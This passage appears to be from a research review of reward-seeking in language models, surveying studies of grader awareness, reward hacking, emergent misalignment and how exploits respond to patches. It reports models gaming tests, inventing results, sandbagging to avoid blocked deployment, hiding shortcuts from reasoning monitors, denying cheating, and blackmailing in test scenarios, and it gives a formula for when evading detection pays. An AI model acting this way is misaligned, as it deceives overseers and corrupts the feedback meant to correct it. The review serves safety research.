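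| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader was supposed to favor completion, and for the late checkpoint they were about 68 times as high.

Most of the late checkpoint's change came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. The other copy broke its promise about as often as the checkpoint had before reading any documents. So the late checkpoint was able to keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

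In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It raised the option of admitting that it could not finish, then wrote that the grader would run unit tests and that these would fail. It went on to make the promise but did not keep it.

A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late. But the documents described dilemmas much like the one in the promise test, so the copies had less to infer than a model that has learned only that it has a grader.

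### What the model wrote about its graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied the written reasoning from the same o3 run. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a prompt presents. For example, a model playing a factory's quality inspector is metagaming if it reasons about how a scoring program will score its report.

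Metagaming increased during capabilities RL, both in tests of alignment and in hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 percent early on to 20.6 percent later, although this part of its training contained no alignment tasks. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often. In the task about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not cause the increase there.

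The model's reasoning also responded to incentives. In one question-and-answer test, the prompt tells the model that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. In this test, the model's discussion of being evaluated grew over the course of training. It did not grow significantly in a matched version where scoring below the threshold blocks deployment. If the model had only picked up a habit of mentioning tests, it should have mentioned them more in both versions.

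The model's behavior did not always change when it thought more about graders. In a test that tempts it to give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended near where it began. The model could also be confused about who was watching, and used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, as a loose term for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation.

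Over this stretch of training, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking, even though the model was paying more attention to its grader. OpenAI could have missed subtle exploits, such as answers that only look thorough. But thinking about a grader can also help a model do a task properly, for instance by prompting it to check a requirement that hidden tests might cover. If so, accurate graders could also reinforce such thinking, and correcting reward errors would remove only part of the pressure towards reward-seeking.

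Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, the rate fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples in the record-falsification task, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in an impossible coding task. The larger drop could mean that the model stopped thinking about oversight, or only that it stopped writing such thoughts down.

### Are the models only answering an obvious cue?

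Many of these tests are contrived. If a prompt puts a note about a grader next to a trivial request, a model may use the note just because it seems to be there for a reason.

The objection fits the toy environment in which o3 decoded a hint written in brainfuck. In that environment, the user might ask for an odd number while a block of metadata suggests that the grader rewards even ones. The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. Obviousness alone doesn't explain the increase, because an obvious hint should be obvious to the early checkpoint too, although a later checkpoint might read prompts more closely. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned. It sometimes did so even when told that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, after persuading itself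 that the threat was a bluff.

Contrastive documents partly avoid the problem because the prompt no longer states what the grader wants, though it can still look like a test. The researchers included the ten ethical coding tasks because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The rise on short, routine Python tasks is therefore better evidence against the objection than the average over all 14 tasks.

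Evidence from ordinary use partly supports the objection. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of recent conversations with its internal Codex coding agents and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These figures cover only thoughts that newer models wrote down, after safety training. The low rates suggest that models mostly reason this way when a task resembles a test, as nostalgebraist proposed. Users would then notice little of it, but this is less reassuring about training, where tasks resemble tests by design and any exploit the model finds will be reinforced.

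### Two DeepSeek models of the same size

The o3 run has no published counterpart elsewhere, but two Chinese models allow another comparison at fixed size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both have 671 billion parameters, with the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested both on long tasks with files and tools, such as tracing a fault through server logs. V3 used an exploit 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for the overall rates do not overlap.

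In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions, inferred that the script never loads the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. This exploit required predicting what the grader would check, but others in the benchmark, such as copying answers from a file left beside the task, don't. The exploit rate therefore doesn't measure reward-seeking directly.

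Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. The difference in exploit rates might come from V3's training discouraging exploits, R1-Zero's encouraging them, or both. Results from other companies show a similar pattern but are less controlled. OpenAI's o3-mini, marketed as a small reasoning model, used exploits in 7.1 percent of cases, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did so in 0.9 percent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the DeepSeek comparison as suggestive but does not infer a general effect of size from differences between models' hacking rates.

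RL does not always lead models to use exploits frequently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with RL, and neither used an exploit on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same loopholes, their exploit rates were 1.8 and 1.2 percent, respectively. Each increase is too small to be conclusive on its own, but all 13 models in the benchmark used more exploits when the tasks were harder to solve honestly.

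### Unspoken thoughts in Claude

Anthropic has checked whether Claude models think about graders in training episodes that never mention one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes early training versions that speculated openly about graders. One, while setting up a social-media post for a business, listed what "the grader" would probably check. Another could not schedule a lesson because the requested date had passed, and wondered whether the grader's clock was running behind. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model.

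A model might keep thinking about graders without writing it down. To look for this, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates patterns of activity inside a model into short descriptions. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning, decoded the activity at 50 points in each and had a Claude model classify the descriptions. In about 5 percent of episodes, the descriptions referred to grading although neither the prompt nor the model's own text did. In 0.5 percent of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic does not trust the tool to give precise rates.

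Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports how signs of grader awareness changed during training. Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their AI graders. In the more exploitable environments, these signs increased in both the decoded activity and the written reasoning, though far fewer cases appeared in the written reasoning. Most of the increase was in passive awareness that a grader existed, with a smaller increase in awareness that looked exploitative. These measurements come from a different version of the model, which Anthropic says could behave quite differently from the one it released.

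Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It measured how the model's internal activity changed when a mention of grading was added to a phrase about writing code, then suppressed that difference while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions, and its reward for behaviour fell. The content of its solutions changed little, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies.

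These habits resemble the imaginary coding assistant's claims to have checked its work, because they make the work look better to a reader. Suppressing thoughts about grading made the habits less common, which suggests that they partly depended on those thoughts. But they also became less common when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, even though grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts was also triggering them. A mixture of reflex and attention to the grader would fit both results.

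A later card, for Claude Sonnet 5, reports that the model said significantly more often than its predecessors that it was being evaluated. According to Anthropic, this has had modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. Recognising an evaluation is related to tracking a grader, but a model can do one without the other.

### Does size matter by itself?

To isolate the effect of size, an experiment would need models of several sizes with the same pretraining data and the same RL, each tested on tasks about equally hard for it. Thaman's models used more exploits on harder tasks, so if all the models were given the same tasks, a larger one could use fewer exploits only because the tasks were easier for it. No published experiment appears to have met all these conditions for reward-seeking, and the existing evidence is thin.

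Beigi and colleagues provide the closest evidence on exploits. In their flawed coding environment, models began to hack visibly only above a certain size, when they could also answer questions about what the tests would accept. This suggests that visible hacking requires a minimum level of ability, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking keeps rising beyond that level. Training also affected how well models of a fixed size understood the tests. In all three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the version trained to follow instructions scored higher on this understanding than the raw pretrained version, with 0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3.

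Khalifa and colleagues write that larger models were more vulnerable to reward hacking in their experiments, but the three models they tested on ordinary programming problems all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen3-8B, cheated least. In the low-harm experiment described earlier, GPT-4.1 carried its exploits over to new tasks more than GPT-4.1-mini did, but OpenAI has not said how the two models' training differed.

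Studies of evaluation awareness have compared more sizes, with conflicting results. In these studies, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a regular increase in evaluation awareness with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper left out the Qwen family because Qwen's results looked anomalous.

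*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that probes did not get steadily better at detecting test prompts as models grew in either family it examined, Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 2, the best score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. A probe shows only that information is present in a model, so even a clear trend would not have shown that larger models act on it.

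### Knowledge of training

The promise experiment gives some idea of how knowledge of the grader affects behavior without more RL. An early and a late checkpoint read the same documents about their grader. Reversing what the documents said changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. Information about the grader therefore had a limited effect until further training made the model inclined to use it.

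Knowledge could matter more as models come to understand that training changes them. A model that understood this might seek reward, or give it up, to keep its other goals, as the influence-seeker described earlier would. There is weak evidence of such behaviour in the released o3. In the question-and-answer test where a high score blocks deployment, it deliberately did badly in 10.8 percent of samples, compared with 1.7 percent for the late checkpoint. According to OpenAI, the consequences for its deployment or abilities seemed to be at least part of the reason. But the prompt described those consequences, so the test doesn't show that o3 would have thought of them on its own.

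## Does learning to exploit feedback change a model's wider motivation?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) found that a model that learned to exploit its feedback on coding tasks also became more willing to lie to its users and sabotage its developers' work. If exploits were only local quirks, learning them should not have had this effect.

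Researchers started with a pretrained model and told it how to cheat on coding tests, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. The exploits, such as ending the test program early, were the same three that Beigi and colleagues later used. The researchers then trained the model on vulnerable coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. It learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its misalignment scores rose across the researchers' tests. It faked agreement with its training, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage safety research.

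The documents did not raise the misalignment scores before the model began to cheat, and preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour. The cheating therefore seems to have caused the wider misbehaviour, rather than coding practice or the documents. Helping a malicious stranger would have earned no reward on the coding tasks, so it is hard to explain as an exploit carried over from them.

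The researchers also gave the model ordinary safety training on chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better. Learning to cheat had given the model bad motives that extended well beyond coding tests, but after the chat training it acted on them only in some settings, as a kludge might.

### Reproductions with open models

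*Shallow Beliefs* reports the same link in Llama 3.3 70B. The model trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and its prompt described two exploits. Misalignment rose as cheating increased sharply, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained with the loopholes closed also ended up less misaligned than those that cheated.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, using hard competition problems and the same three exploits. They also trained comparison models the same way but with the exploits disabled.

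Two of the tests accounted for most of the misalignment. In one, the model assists a trading firm whose board will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can invent a violation. In the other, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misaligned thoughts. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses for some of the most affected models, along with their results on general questions, such as what the model would wish for.

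| Model and how it learned of the exploits | General questions | Framing a colleague | Stopping the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 15 | 15 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 4 | 18 |

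In the runs with documents, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned overall than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat when its prompt described the exploits, but its misalignment barely increased.

The general questions may be a poor test for models like these, so the low rates on them might not mean that the models' characters stayed nearly the same. When Golechha and colleagues finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, its answers to those questions also changed little.

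### Models that found the exploits themselves

The researchers in both reproductions told the models about the exploits, as Anthropic had in its experiment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov instead left Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b to discover exploits through reinforcement learning. Some of their training tasks were existing software problems with exploitable grading. Others were new tasks that checked solutions in many ways, so that no single trick would always work. They introduced the tasks in an order that encouraged exploration, and did not penalise the models for drifting from their starting points.

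Both models learned to cheat often. gpt-oss-120b usually either overwrote test files or read the expected outputs and returned them. It often wrote something like "let's cheat" first. Kimi mostly hard-coded the expected outputs, and the researchers never saw it say it would cheat.

The models also cheated more than before on several kinds of task absent from training, such as a chess match against a strong engine. In one new test, a model could speed up its calculations by obtaining more processors than the rules allowed. gpt-oss-120b cheated more on this test as training went on, but it did so by doing the long calculations before the timer started, which the researchers had not expected.

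Both models pursued reward more often than the originals on tests of reward-seeking, mainly where the tasks involved coding or the scoring was fairly obvious. They did not become broadly misaligned. On the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, both scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes tried to disrupt the monitor at both points. Misaligned answers to the general questions stayed at around 1 percent. An automated audit of gpt-oss-120b found no significant difference from the original, and results on a benchmark of unethical choices in text games were too noisy to support a conclusion.

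Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that the model must never do it. If breaking such a rule taught a model to see itself as bad, misalignment should have increased. Reward and cheating fell for a while and then recovered, but the misalignment scores stayed near zero. The models never mentioned the new instruction in the transcripts the researchers read, so they may have learned to ignore it without treating their behaviour as disobedience.

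Standard tests could have missed some misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model can show none on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues that resemble its bad training data. A reader of the June study asked whether the researchers had tested for this with coding prompts like those used in training. The question matters because Anthropic's model behaved well in chat but badly with tools. The June tests did include some work with tools, though.

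The belief tests described earlier also used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit coding tests. These were probably not the models from the June study, although the two projects shared some contributors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* says that Redwood Research trained them and will describe them in a forthcoming paper. Both Redwood models had learned to edit test files, whereas the June version of Kimi mostly hard-coded outputs. The large shift towards the grader in Redwood's gpt-oss-120b may therefore not have occurred in the June version.

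### Why do the results differ?

The studies used different models and told them different things about the exploits.

| Model | How it learned of the exploits | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretrained model | Documents or prompt | Strong across the tests |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear increase |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | Documents or prompt | Increase on some tests |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompt | Little or none |
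| gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | None found |

Every model that became clearly misaligned had first read descriptions of the exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such descriptions may lead a model to group separate exploits as "reward hacking", which it already associates with malicious characters. A model that discovers the exploits for itself might treat them only as ways to finish a task. However, describing the exploits to gpt-oss-120b was not enough to make it misaligned, and none of these studies trained Llama or Olmo to cheat without first describing the exploits.

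Anthropic's result did not depend on documents that present cheating as misconduct, though such documents might strengthen the association between cheating and misalignment. Its default documents neither stressed nor played down that link. *Shallow Beliefs* tested the opposite framing with about 56,000 documents presenting cheating as a helpful way to find faults in training. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The proposed explanation is that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment while appearing to weaken it.

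Another set of documents had the intended effect. They described models that cheat as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Llama became noticeably more consequentialist when it learned to cheat after reading these documents, but not when it learned to cheat without them. What a model associates with cheating can therefore affect what else it learns from cheating, although replacing an old association may be harder than adding a new one. Telling Llama in the training prompt that it was allowed to cheat, a method known as inoculation prompting, did prevent the rise in its misalignment.

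Earlier safety training is another possible cause. Anthropic began with a pretrained model, and the Olmo models had received only limited training as assistants. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi were finished assistants. In a separate experiment, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers in a narrow subject. The model became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in versions that had not learned to refuse harmful requests. But safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Llama that became misaligned was also a finished assistant.

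*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested how well a trained character withstands rewards for breaking its rules. The researchers taught versions of gpt-oss-20b to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation, then trained two of them on some of the June study's coding tasks. The same training raised the original model's cheating on one set of impossible coding problems from 3 to 38 percent. The models with a trained character also learned to cheat on impossible coding problems, but some of their character survived, since they still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the training.

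In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The models with a trained character preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so for only 34 percent. A model can evidently learn to break a rule without openly rejecting it. Its answers can still help someone cause harm, but this behaviour differs from the open malice that emergent misalignment sometimes produces.

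The method of training may matter as well. Both models in the June study became broadly misaligned when the researchers finetuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Finetuning makes a model imitate answers that may be quite unlike its own. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, so it may change the model's character less. But OpenAI's experiment with incorrect answers shows that reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment too. The rewarded behaviour could matter more than the method, since a deliberately wrong answer misleads a user, while an exploit in a coding exercise may hurt nobody.

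Golechha and colleagues expected a wider variety of exploits to cause more misalignment, because the model would have to learn a general mechanism instead of memorising tricks. The June study had more variety and found less misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov raise the opposite possibility, that repeating a few tricks teaches a model "I am a reward hacker", while many different tricks teach it only a set of techniques. They acknowledge thinking of this after seeing the results, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

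Published studies may also overstate how often learning to cheat makes models broadly misaligned. A reader of the June study reported that several private attempts to produce such misalignment, using reinforcement learning to teach models to cheat, had failed and were never published.

### A drive to score without malice

A drive for high scores need not include a drive to harm anyone. A model could look for exploits across many tasks and still answer kindly when nothing seems to depend on its score. The table compares this possibility with a set of local quirks and with a malign persona, a hostile character that the model adopts in many settings.

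| Situation | Local quirks | Drive to score | Malign persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new grader has a flaw the model can see | Usually misses it | Exploits it | May exploit it |
| A user asks what the model would do with unlimited power | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | May give a hostile answer |
| A stranger asks for help with a crime, and no score is involved | Refuses | Refuses | May help |
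| The grader rewards honesty | Keeps its usual habits | Is honest | May lie anyway |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest example of a model with a drive to score but no malice. In the belief tests, its code increasingly followed the grader's preferences during capabilities RL. In a separate study of the same training run, OpenAI found no case of the model adopting a villainous persona. It also ran two of Anthropic's misalignment tests, one about the model's goals and one of general questions, and saw no misaligned behaviour or reasoning in either. One of the researchers later said that the model "generally seemed pretty reward seeker-y". However, the model had done very little detectable reward hacking during this part of its training, so this example does not show how frequent successful cheating would have affected its character.

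The June models provide weaker evidence of such a drive. They cheated often and showed no sign of malice, but they usually tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped. In a maze task, a model could have found the file that calculated its reward and seen how to exploit it. It rarely looked, though it succeeded when it did. Yudelson and Ivanov therefore think the models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a strong drive for reward. They add that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a strong drive, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration.

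This possibility doesn't fit either original position neatly. A drive to score affects behavior beyond the exploits that training rewarded, unlike a collection of local quirks. But it seems to have left much of these models' existing character in place, rather than replacing it with a single governing aim. Anthropic's model differs from these because it helped malicious actors when there was no obvious score to gain.

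Some misalignment tests cannot distinguish malice from a drive to score well. In the trading test, framing a colleague would increase the AI programme's returns, which a model with a drive to score well might treat as its score. High rates of misalignment on that test are therefore weaker evidence of malice than hostile answers to open questions. Golechha and colleagues also found that telling a cheating Olmo model it was under evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. A model with a drive to score well might respond this way, but so might a malign model trying to avoid detection. The effects were small, and the researchers were not confident in them.

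A model without malice can still do serious harm when it predicts that harm will score well. The record-falsification task in the o3 study pushed the model hard to pursue a goal. The late checkpoint took the misaligned action in 95.2 percent of samples, although OpenAI had found nothing malicious in its reasoning.

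## What happens when exploits are fixed one at a time?

Developers often fix exploits one at a time. When they notice one, they change the grader to stop rewarding it, or they penalise the model for using it. OpenAI dealt with the goblins partly by removing the reward that favoured them.

Suppose the imaginary coding assistant's developers add hidden tests, so that hard-coded answers now fail. If hard-coding was a local quirk, it should fade, but if it came from a general disposition to exploit the grading, the assistant should switch to another exploit, such as making the test program exit early and report success.

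If the assistant finds a new exploit after the fix, it may have a general disposition, or training may have taught it a second habit by trial and error, just as it taught the first. How quickly the new exploit appears is better evidence. Developers could train two copies on the repaired tests, one that used to hard-code and one that had never exploited anything. If the former hard-coder found the next loophole much sooner, something more general than hard-coding must have survived the repair. Beigi and colleagues blocked two of a model's three exploits and it switched to the third, but the model had already encountered that loophole in training.

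After a fix, the pressure to find another exploit depends on how often honest work succeeds. In the equations used earlier, training favours a strategy according to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a new exploit always earns 1, and the assistant has barely begun to use it. On easy problems, where honest work succeeds 95 percent of the time, the exploit earns 0.05 more than average. On hard problems, where honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time, it earns 0.7 more, which is 14 times the advantage. A fix should therefore hold best on tasks the assistant can usually do honestly.

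### Punishing the exploits that someone notices

Developers can only penalise the exploits they find. Suppose the assistant makes four attempts under the security scanner. Two contain ordinary code and score 0.6, and two mislabel the code as third-party and score 1. A reviewer then notices one of the false labels and changes that attempt's score to 0. The table shows the advantages, calculated with the formula given earlier.

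| Attempt | Score before review | Advantage | Score after review | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code (two attempts) | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | +0.14 |
| False label, noticed | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1.54 |
| False label, unnoticed | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.26 |

The penalty helps, since training now slightly favours ordinary code. But it also lowers the average score, so training reinforces the unnoticed false label about a quarter more strongly than before.

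If the reviewer misses half of the false labels at random, little harm results, because mislabelling then earns 0.5 on average, less than ordinary code, and the assistant should learn to stop. The harm is greater when the assistant can influence what the reviewer notices. For example, if the reviewer catches false labels only when the closing report mentions them, training can teach the assistant to leave them out of the report.

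In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes a hypothetical company, Magma, which discovers that its capable model Alex has lied to an evaluator or exploited a security hole, and changes the reward for that episode to a large negative number. Cotra thinks Alex would learn to avoid such actions only when people might plausibly find out and penalise them later. Alex would still be maximising reward, but it would care about the reward recorded after all corrections.

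An exploit is worth using, for a model that reasons this way, when

chance of being caught < g / (g + L)

where g is the extra reward if nobody notices and L is the reward lost if somebody does. With the scanner, g is 0.4 and L is 0.6, so mislabelling pays when the chance of being caught is below 40 percent. Multiplying the loss by ten lowers that threshold to about 6 percent, but not to zero.

Suppose the assistant uses every one of 100 opportunities to exploit a grader. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the exploits in half of these cases and 5 percent in the other half. An assistant that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would face an average 47.5 percent chance of being caught, and should stop exploiting altogether. One that could tell them apart would give up only the risky half. Its developers would see the number of discovered exploits fall from about 47 to two or three, a drop of about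 95 percent, although the actual number had only halved.

Magma could also set traps by giving Alex apparent chances to tamper with its reward and penalising it for taking them. Cotra agrees that this would make Alex more cautious, even about some real opportunities that it mistook for traps. But if Alex found a software flaw that no human knew enough to recognise, it could be fairly sure that nobody had planted it.

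One objection is that early penalties might produce a lasting aversion to cheating. Children learn not to steal at an age when adults can easily catch them, and most still don't steal when they grow up, even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive steady rewards for deception. She also argues that her hypothetical model, Alex, would already know a lot about reward before this training began, unlike an impressionable child. However, deception can't be rewarded if the model never tries it, and a few early penalties might stop it from exploring exploits at all. This possibility is consistent with the behavioral selection model. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, retraining made reward tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it, which fits either account.

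### Closing the loophole

Thaman found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to files the model didn't need, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps to do honestly. It instead found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 searched the log as intended.

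The models apparently found no immediate replacement for most exploits, as the local-quirk view predicts. But Thaman changed only the environments, not the models, so nothing in the experiment suggests that o3 would ignore the answers if the file were restored. The models also had only 15 minutes for each task and no further training in which to discover another exploit, and a general disposition might appear only over many attempts.

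The detection method could have missed a replacement too. Thaman's software identifies exploits with fixed rules, which Thaman warns may not recognise new strategies. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare one.

Less encouragingly, two Claude models used exploits only on the harder versions of the tasks. Thaman infers that their training suppresses exploits only when the models can find an honest solution. The increases in exploit use were small, but they match the earlier calculation about easy and hard problems.

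Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested the same idea during training. They let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the tests that graded their code, and saw the rebound described earlier. The models first replaced the tests with new checks that their own programs failed, then gave up rewriting tests. When they started again, they replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five repetitions.

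To find out why the models returned to rewriting, Wu and Tang switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to rewriting. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, and both models returned to rewriting sooner as the limit was lowered from 50 to 10. Rewarding honest solutions therefore seems to have held the exploit back.

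In this experiment, the models' first attempts at the exploit failed because the models wrote them badly, not because anyone patched it. The models later returned to the same loophole with a better technique. This resembles a repair that blocks a clumsy version of an exploit but leaves a subtler one available. Models can return to a loophole this way without seeking reward. Wu and Tang measured patterns of internal activity associated with shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation, and the shortcut pattern followed the hacking most closely. They interpret this as opportunism rather than strategic thinking about the evaluator.

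Developers can also try to block an exploit by forbidding it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut cheating from about a third of attempts to less than a tenth, but four models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for published solutions to probing the system that ran the test. Models might have switched to probing because the prompt ruled out web searches. Or the instructions might have reduced web searches more than probing, without any model switching.

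### When the penalty falls on the model's reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so the drop did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts. Google used the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

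This resembles Cotra's prediction, although the model may not have intended to hide anything. The penalty made the model less likely to write about shortcuts, but it could still earn reward by taking them. A model with only local quirks could change in the same way, so the case is weak evidence about motives. But it shows that a penalty can remove the signs of an exploit more effectively than it removes the exploit itself.

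Developers can't rely on a model to report its exploits even without such a penalty. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in writing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in one set of cybersecurity tests would not admit to cheating when asked. METR had earlier found, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them and used them anyway. So a developer learns little by asking a repaired model whether it would still cheat.

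### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same benchmark.

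| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 percent, so there is very little cheating to explain at the lowest rates.

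Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. That is a serious fault, but the agent was not necessarily trying to exploit a grader.

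The figures compare different companies' models, and don't show how any one model behaved before and after a repair. The rates at OpenAI and Anthropic may be low because training weakened a general disposition to exploit graders, or because the companies improved their graders, so that training no longer rewarded the more obvious exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming, while hidden tests added little. A company that used such a judge in training could remove many blatant exploits, one kind at a time, and still reward ambiguous ones such as an exaggerated report.

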